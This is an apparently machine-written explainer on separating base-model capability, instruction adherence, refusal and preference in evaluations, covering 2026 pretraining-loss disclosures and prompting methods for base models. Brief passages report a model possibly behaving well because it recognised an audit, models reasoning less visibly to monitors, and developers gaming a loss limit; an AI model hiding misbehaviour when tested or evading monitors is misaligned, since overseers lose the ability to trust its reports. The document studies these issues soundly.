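# Evaluating base-model capability, instruction adherence and preference alignment separately

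## Base models, assistants and what a single score mixes together

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training*, which is all the training after that, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Evaluators run the assistant on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, and report the share it gets right.

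That share depends on what the model can do, whether the assistant refused to answer, whether it put the answer where the scoring program checks and, on some benchmarks, whether a judge rated the response highly. The main reason to measure these factors separately is that they come from different parts of training and need different fixes when they go wrong.

### From text prediction to an assistant

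Models read text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a word or part of one. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example "The study found that". A model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women", 5% on "men" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Success is measured by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the next word was "participants", the loss at that position is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. If the model had put 50% on that word, the loss would be about 0.7.

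This objective does not specifically reward answering questions. The course slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* show how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It gives George W. Bush, then adds that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida and John McCain was a senator from Arizona. An assistant given the same words replies that it was George W. Bush and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but a scoring program that compares the whole output with "George W. Bush" would mark the base model wrong. The difference can be even larger with an actual question, because a base model may follow one quiz question with another, as if it were continuing a quiz sheet.

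Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides post-training into three methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. The model trains on requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, used roughly 13,000 such pairs written by people, while later systems often use millions, many of them machine-written.
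- *Preference optimisation* starts from comparisons. Judges see several answers to one prompt and rank them. In the classic version, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the comparisons themselves.
- *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. The model makes attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

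Post-training's growing share of computing makes it at least doubtful that pretraining supplies all of a model's ability and post-training changes only how it responds. Lambert shows estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining falls from 67% of computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, and post-training rises from 5% to 55%.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also blurred, because many developers now add *mid-training*, a late part of pretraining on selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between the two, usually with more specialised data than pretraining and often with some text formatted as instructions. The larger Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI had about 5.5 trillion tokens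 of initial pretraining, followed by mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens each. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe including instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data to prepare the model for post-training.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, report a more extreme case from NVIDIA. Their mid-training ran for up to 500 billion tokens, and a tenth of the mixture consisted of agent transcripts, which are records of models using tools to carry out tasks. They formatted these in the same chat template that the later assistant uses, and trained only on the assistant's side of each transcript, as in supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is still a base model by the usual definition, though it has trained on up to about 50 billion tokens of agent transcripts. So when a recent base model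 follows an instruction, it may be because of its mid-training data.

### Four things to measure

*Capability* is what a model can do under the best prompting or light adaptation that evaluators find. The concept fully applies to base models. To measure capability alone, evaluators have to keep other factors from lowering the score. They can put solved examples in the prompt to show the expected form of the answer, compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers without asking it to write anything, or accept a correct answer in any form.

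The effect of answer processing on benchmark scores varies widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break during its preliminary reasoning, so the scoring program received an empty answer. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer, recovered 85.9 percentage points. That effect was unusually large. Changing the program that extracts answers altered the scores of eight of the ten models, with a median effect of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7, and a score alone doesn't show how large the effect was. The audit found no benchmark among the eight that was meant to test format.

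*Instruction adherence* is how often an answer meets the explicit requirements of the request, whether or not its content is right. If a request asks for three bullet points, an answer with three false ones still meets that requirement. To measure adherence separately, evaluators check the requirements and leave the content ungraded. With a base model, they can check only whether it continues a pattern already set in the prompt. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of adherence alone, with up to 20 constraints on an answer. Compliance in the five models tested varied with the type of constraint, the number of constraints and their position in the prompt, so a single adherence score combines the effects of all three.

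A more capable model does not always follow instructions better. In *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ beat GPT-4o on final accuracy but kept to the required format less often than models with only 7 billion parameters. The results in *LiveProteinBench* (2025) are harder to interpret. Small models fine-tuned on protein science generally did worse than large general ones, and the paper attributes a significant part of this to format. One specialised model, Evolla, reasoned step by step in its own layout instead of the requested one. The specialised models may also know less, but their low scores cannot show whether they do.

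*Refusal rate* is the share of requests in a given set that a model declines. It should be reported with a description of the set, because a 90% rate is what developers want on requests for help with a poisoning but would be over-refusal on requests for soup recipes. A base model can write refusals because they occur in its training text, but it has not yet been post-trained to follow a policy on what to decline. Its refusal rate therefore mostly reflects its training documents and how the prompt frames the request.

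To measure refusal alone, evaluators count declined requests and ignore the quality of the other answers. They also need requests that are easy enough for the model, or they may mistake inability for unwillingness. For this reason, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use easy questions to measure *propensities*, meaning tendencies such as risk aversion or answering beyond one's knowledge. They also explain why propensities need different mathematics from abilities. In a standard model of test-taking, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply the curve rises and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so more ability always helps. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then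 likely between b₁ and b₂ and less likely on either side. Refusal has this shape on any test that mixes harmless and harmful requests, because a model fails if it declines everything or nothing.

*Preference alignment* is how closely a model's answers match what human or model judges prefer. Judges can vote on a base model's output, but their votes would mostly reflect its failure to stay on the question. To measure preference alone in an assistant, evaluators have to compare answers that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, so that judges choose based on other qualities, such as tone, length, layout and helpfulness.

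*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides tests differently, by what a model can do, what it will do by default and how it carries out instructions.

### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky in 1965, linguists have distinguished *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define both terms without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A test result can therefore misstate competence in either direction. A student who cheats can do well without competence, while a nervous student can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that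 language model researchers almost always guard against the first error and forget the second.

A grammar test is a good example. An evaluator can show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to reply 1 or 2 for the better English sentence, or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The two methods give different results, and comparing probabilities often gives better ones because it doesn't require the model to judge grammar in a prescribed format, which is unrelated to tracking whether verbs agree with their subjects.

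This matters most for base models, which are worst at the prescribed format. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that in false-belief tests, where the model must work out what a character wrongly believes, a base model may be unable to reply as the test requires but still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a general distinction between competence, measured by the probabilities, and performance, measured by prompted behaviour. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared base and chat versions of the same models, and its results fit this distinction. Instruction tuning improved performance on language tasks but did not significantly change the measure of underlying competence. That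 result concerns grammar and word meaning, and may not extend to mathematics or programming, where post-training is far heavier.

The definition is weak because it depends on "ideal conditions", and nobody knows what those are for a given model. Some models fail a hard problem with a small limit on reasoning tokens but solve it with a larger one. Any measured capability is therefore closer to a lower bound, the most that evaluators have brought out so far. Using an identical prompt for base and instruction-tuned models may also be unfair to one of them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds the same sentence-completion prompt, then retested 21 of the tuned models with questions in each model's own chat format, in case the first prompt had put them at a disadvantage.

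Chance also affects the score, because most models sample their answers and a second attempt at the same problem can turn out differently. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over the problems. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem. With five attempts, the first model stays at 50% and the second reaches about 97%. If all five attempts have to succeed, the second drops to about 3%.

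Real models show milder versions of this. Pass@k usually repeats the same prompt, but Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, varied the wording of each question. They compared 118 pairs of models whose average success was within two points of each other. In about half the pairs, the models changed places depending on whether they had to succeed on at least one of five wordings or on all five. Anyone who reports capability has to say which of these standards they mean.

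### A worked example

Suppose model A can correctly answer 80% of the questions on a test, but it refuses 5% of the questions and breaks the required format in 10% of the rest. Model B can correctly answer 72%, never refuses and keeps the format 99% of the time. The benchmark gives a point only for a correct answer in the right format.

| | Knows the answer | Does not refuse | Keeps the format | Score |
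|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 95% | 90% | 68.4% |
| Model B | 72% | 100% | 99% | 71.3% |

Each score is the product of the other three numbers in its row. B scores about three points higher, although A is capable of answering eight more questions in every hundred. B may be the better choice for a program that needs the format, but the scores give the wrong answer about which model has learned more or which would be better after a little more training.

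The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that refusals and format errors are equally likely on questions the model would answer correctly and on those it would get wrong, which may not be true. Model A loses 14.5% of all questions to refusals or format errors (5%, plus a tenth of the remaining 95%). It would score 80% if it would have got all of those questions wrong anyway, and 65.5% if it would have got them all right. B's score can only vary between 71% and 72%. Under independence, a fifth of A's losses fall on questions it would get wrong. If that share exceeds about two fifths, A scores higher than B.

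A departure is plausible in either direction. Refusals cluster by topic, so a model that is strong in virology but declines virology questions loses points on questions it could have answered. Format errors can cluster on harder questions. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026) measured how often models returned findings from papers in the requested structure. In one part of the test, the most common error was an empty list under the correct heading, typically on the harder steps. A model may return an empty list because it found nothing, in which case the count of format errors includes some failures of capability. But format compliance did not track overall answer quality across models, so no standard correction applies.

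For every question, evaluators can record whether the model answered, whether the output had the right form and whether the content was correct on a lenient reading. They can then calculate the shares by counting, without assuming that the three outcomes are independent. Correctness remains unknown for refused questions, since a refusal gives no evidence about what the model knows. Measuring it there takes another prompt or a version of the model that does not refuse.

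## The pretraining loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Measuring a base model's log-perplexity, or loss, on text it has not trained on avoids refusals and format errors, because the model never writes an answer. OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but laboratories rarely publish it.

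On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to agree on limits to development based partly on loss. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of reasons not to rely on it. Kaplan set the losses beside capability scores for the finished models, so the exchange gives unusually direct evidence on how well a base model's loss predicts the ability of the assistant built from it.

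### Log-perplexity, perplexity and bits per byte

If a text has N tokens and the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th one, the log-perplexity, or loss, is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. *Perplexity* is e^L, or one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A model that gives 8% to one actual token and 50% to the next has a loss of (2.53 + 0.69)/2 = 1.61 and a perplexity of 5. A model that gave equal probability to five tokens at each step, including the actual one, would score the same. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

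Prediction and compression are mathematically the same problem. A compression program can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Pachocki therefore describes pretraining as training a compressor.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Bits per byte* removes this dependence. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and dividing again by b, the average number of bytes in a token, spreads those bits over the text itself:

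bits per byte = L / (b · ln 2)

A model with a higher loss per token can still compress text better if its tokens are longer. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 nats per token with tokens of 4.4 bytes, and another has a loss of 0.80 with tokens of 3.6 bytes. The first comes to 0.90/(4.4 × 0.693) = 0.295 bits per byte, and the second to 0.80/(3.6 × 0.693) = 0.321. On a passage of 1,000 bytes, the first model makes about 227 predictions with a total loss of 205 nats, while the second makes about 278 easier predictions with a total loss of 222. The first could shrink the text to about 1/27 of its size, not counting the space the model takes up.

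Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of Pachocki's post that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them better predictors. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right that the units can be converted, but no conversion makes the two companies' losses comparable, because the companies test on different text.

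### What the curves show

OpenAI measured its models on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists all fourteen points in OpenAI's chart. The table gives ten of them, with perplexities calculated assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Date | Base model of | Loss | Perplexity |
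|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and 5.1 | 0.893 | 2.44 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 2.33 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 2.19 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
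| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The loss fell by 0.020 in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then by 0.127 in the 11 months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

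Anthropic's loss values come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had 0.279. The loss was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026.

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but each company tests on its own code, and Kaplan warns that the scales are not comparable, according to The Rupture Brief. The lower losses therefore don't show that Anthropic's models are better predictors. The curves can still be compared by how much their slopes change. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and about twice as fast from there to the November model. Both companies' pretraining progress sped up in 2026, though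 Anthropic's sped up much less than OpenAI's.

### Pachocki's case for loss as a measure of general ability

Pachocki's main premise is that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning and other later methods bring out abilities the model already has. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. If the premise is right, measuring pretraining also measures nearly all of the final model's abilities.

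Loss also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. 日本時事新聞 reports Pachocki's example that today's tests would be almost meaningless for GPT-2 or GPT-3, while GPT-4 nearly solved the tests of their time. Loss on a fixed text still distinguishes all these models. It can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, and it can fall before anyone has thought of a test for the abilities that come with it. In OpenAI's internal trials on open mathematical problems, groundbreaking results began to come in quick succession after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

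*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) gave earlier evidence that compression is linked to ability. It compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found that average scores had an almost linear relationship with the number of bits each model needed per character of text. The result is strong for averages but is weaker evidence about single tasks, where scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short stretch. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) similarly notes that the log-perplexity in the OpenAI chart measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived performance in practice.

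Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four from the post in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*: loss is hard to compare across laboratories, it is not tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown.

The floor is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some of what people write can't be predicted from what came before. The size of an improvement can't be judged without knowing the floor. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.60, but 13% if it is 0.30.

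OpenAI's own chart shows that loss is detached from useful evaluations. It labels some points with abilities, such as "cybersecurity expert" for GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.828, but OpenAI could write those labels only after it had the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

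### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. (Another base-model measurement useful for forecasts is whether the model ranks good responses above bad ones.) But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, most importantly because it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

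The evidence is a comparison with a capability index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed the Epoch Capabilities Index to combine many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses the S-shaped curve from test theory, σ(a(θ − b)), with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Fitting finds the ability θ of each model, and the difficulty b and steepness a of each benchmark, that together best reproduce the known scores. A model therefore gets an index even if it has taken only some of the benchmarks, and hard benchmarks can separate strong models when easy ones no longer do. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic's version adds the company's internal benchmarks to the public ones.

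机器之心 reports these pairs from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Loss on its own company's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

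The four OpenAI models also make it possible to roughly separate the two influences. GPT-4o and o1 share one position on OpenAI's chart, so the 15.5-point difference in their scores must come from something after pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without reasoning at length first, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores ten points higher. Loss therefore predicted ability when the two models worked in a similar way, but not when one of them had learned to reason. Pretraining does not account for all of the ten points, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months later and OpenAI's post-training had presumably improved too.

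The 15.5 points have two sources that the comparison can't separate. Reinforcement learning changed o1, and o1 uses far more computation on each answer because it writes out its reasoning. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

The public version of the index comes with error ranges. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's version is about as precise, the three points between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be noise, while the gaps of 10 to 15 points are probably real. The units also depend partly on the fitted curve, as with IQ, so ten points at one level may not represent the same gain as ten points at another. Comparisons within one company are safer than comparisons between the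 two, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them.

Anthropic's recent models fit Pachocki's view much better than the three Sonnets do. 机器之心 gives the loss and index for seven models from June 2026 onwards, from Fable 5 (loss 0.250, index 169.9) to the unreleased November model (0.225 and 186.3). The model with the lower loss has the higher index in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. The exception is Opus 5.5, which has a higher loss than an internal model from August but scores 1.6 points more. Part of this agreement arises because later models have both better pretraining and better post-training.

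Over longer periods, the same drop in loss has come with different gains in ability. Epoch AI found that the best index score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived, while OpenAI's loss hardly moved in those years. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times faster, but according to 机器之心, METR's analysis found no acceleration of similar size in the index.

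### Worse numbers without worse models

Kaplan also objects that developers could raise a model's loss on purpose while giving up almost nothing. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this, including changing the learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining, adding training objectives and using test text formatted differently from the training text. None of these necessarily weakens the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that wanted to lower its capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which auditors could detect more easily.

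The formula shows why this is easy. Several replies to Pachocki give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would also raise the loss. Suppose one token in every hundred of the test text is a formatting mark to which the model gives a probability of one in a million. Each such token has a loss of 13.8 nats, which adds about 0.14 to the average, more than OpenAI's entire improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The same thing can happen by accident, so a high loss is weaker evidence of low ability than a low loss is of high ability.

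The remaining objection concerns safety. If developers limited only pretraining, Kaplan expects them to put smaller base models through heavier reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and intense training on even one with a badly designed reward can make misbehaviour worse. In support, Kaplan gives scores from an automated audit of four models that entered post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour:

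- Haiku 5.5: 3.19
- Sonnet 5.5: 3.10
- Opus 5.5: 2.79
- Fable 5.2: 2.67

The models built on larger and stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness and may have behaved well because it recognised the test. OpenAI has also found that models with a lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which is a drawback because it leaves less for a monitor to read.

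### Doubts about OpenAI's measurement

Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected its curve for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about twice as many different tokens and so tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces. If the new tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, a model that compressed the code as well as GPT-4 Turbo, whose loss was 0.909, would have a loss of about 0.954. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and the flat part of the curve would be less flat than it looks. Publishing the losses in bits per byte would show whether GPT-4o improved.

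The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 2/√10,000 = 0.02, which equals the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Tokens from the same file resemble one another, so the real error would be larger. But every model was tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's. Sampling error could plausibly reorder the models of 2023 to 2025, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of 0.127.

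A systematic bias is harder to rule out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, since recent models train with more emphasis on code and OpenAI tests on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had already described the general problem in *Paloma*. Evaluations usually report perplexity on a single body of text that mixes different kinds of language, so the team built a benchmark that measures fit to 546 domains separately. OpenAI's curve covers only one domain, which is private.

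### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but a few chosen examples can't give a typical rate. Ivanov estimated that rate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026), using models with downloadable weights, whose loss anyone can measure.

The sample was every open-weight reasoning model with a known base model and a score on Epoch AI's index, except one that was too large for Ivanov's machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all of it written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for tokenizers. The next step was to fit a linear formula:

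index = constant + β · (loss of the base model) + γ · (release date of the finished model)

The coefficient γ, the yearly gain for models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era, so γ is 52% of their yearly gain (interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, progress would continue at about half its pace with no improvement in pretraining loss.

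The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the index, and the result hardly depends on which kind of text Ivanov used. This somewhat eases Ord's worry, although the evidence comes from other companies' models. Loss tends to fall over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of date, but the wide range of model sizes helps because small recent models still have a high loss.

The 52% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 19 models, and it shifts noticeably when the sample is restricted to a single laboratory, though it stays within the error bars. The release date stands in for everything apart from loss that improved over those 18 months, so γ includes post-training, longer reasoning at the time of answering, and any mid-training data that raised benchmark scores without improving general prediction. Measured against Epoch AI's own frontier trend of 16.6 points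 a year, the share would be 42%.

Ivanov is unsure whether the rate applies to closed models, particularly if a limit on loss left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. Anthropic's three Sonnets gained 10.5 points in eight months at a constant loss, or about 16 points a year, more than twice Ivanov's rate. However, the two indices differ, and that period includes the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. Ivanov's sample excludes this step by design, since all 19 of its models could already reason this way.

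## Running software tasks on base models without turning them into assistants

A base model's loss measures how well it predicts text, but developers also want to know which problems it can solve. Because a base model continues documents, evaluators rewrite each task as an unfinished document whose likely continuation contains the answer. They have done this with exam questions since GPT-3. In October 2026, researchers at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University applied this method to software tasks that take dozens of steps.

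### Exam questions for base models

Evaluators usually start the prompt with a few solved questions, a method called few-shot prompting. Multiple-choice questions come in two main formats. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, illustrates both with a school question about what Earth's core is made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the evaluator checks which letter the model finds most probable. In the completion format, the prompt gives the question without the options, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "basalt", "iron" and the other answers as the next words. A model can do well in the completion format without understanding lettered lists.

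The better format depends on the model. OLMo-7B-0424 scored at chance level in the letter format until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its completion scores showed earlier that it was learning the material. But Llama3-70B, a much stronger model, scored 93.7% on a set of science questions in the letter format and only 69.0% in the completion format. Completion limits how high a model can score because the model never sees the alternatives, so it can't handle an option such as "none of the above". Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the higher score.

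Completion scores favor short answers, because an answer's log probability is the sum over its tokens and every extra token lowers it. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters, or by subtracting the log probability that the answer has without the question. Subtraction helps with an answer like "whirlpool bath", which is a rarer phrase than "bathtub" regardless of the question.

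These choices can reverse a comparison. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. Two plausible combinations of settings produced largely opposite rankings, which agreed on just 3 of the 15 pairs of models. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first under one combination and last under the other.

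Qian and colleagues chose between settings by looking for scores that rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and keep models in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. For models with 2 billion parameters, the completion format won 76% of its paired comparisons with other formats, and the letter format won 20%. Scoring the probability of the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, won 93%. Both advantages were smaller in three larger models. The researchers concede that a steady score can still measure something narrow, so these results are evidence about noise more than about validity.

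As with the grammar test described earlier, asking a base model directly tends to work worst. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) used sentence pairs such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The base version of Mistral gave the more plausible sentence a higher probability in 82% of pairs, but its accuracy ranged from 14% to 63% across four prompts that asked about plausibility directly. The instruction-tuned version reached 84% with the best prompt but only 73% by sentence probability, so neither method was fair to both versions.

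### How chat-style tests understate base models

The problem is worse when the model has to write out a solution. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested base models on five mathematics benchmarks and one logic benchmark, using two kinds of prompt. The chat-style prompt tells the model that it is an expert and asks it to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The other is laid out like a textbook page, with several solved examples under the headings "Problem" and "Solution", and generation stops if the model starts to write another problem. The table gives average scores in per cent.

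| Base model | Chat-style prompt | Chat-style prompt with examples | Textbook layout | Textbook layout with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

The two Llama models differ by only 2 points with the chat-style prompt (first column), but by 12 in the last column. Qwen2.5-72B scores almost as well without the textbook layout. A plausible explanation is that its pretraining data already contained many instructions and answers, although the experiment can't confirm this.

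Poor prompts also make scores unstable early in training, when a small change in how often the model uses the right form can affect scores more than any change in its mathematical ability. Luan and colleagues measured stability with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 between scores and training steps means every checkpoint scored higher than the one before. Their methods raised the average τ across nine benchmarks from 0.42 to 0.55 for a 1-billion-parameter model. But on one hard mathematics benchmark τ fell from 0.26 to 0.09, perhaps because the model could solve too few of the problems under any prompt.

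Base models usually score lower than the assistants trained from them, and the wrong prompt can also change how the base models rank against each other. On a Chinese school mathematics test, scores from six Llama base models given chat-style prompts matched the assistants' ranking in 11 of 15 pairs. A textbook layout raised this to 14. Across 16 of the team's own checkpoints, average agreement was much weaker even with the textbook layout, at a τ of 0.26. Choosing between similar checkpoints is harder than telling an 8-billion-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter one.

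Solved examples can bring out a base model's ability without getting it to answer in the requested format. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, depending on the questions, and closed much of the gap with the assistant version. But at most 22% of the base model's answers used the numbered steps that the experiment required.

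### When the base model scores higher

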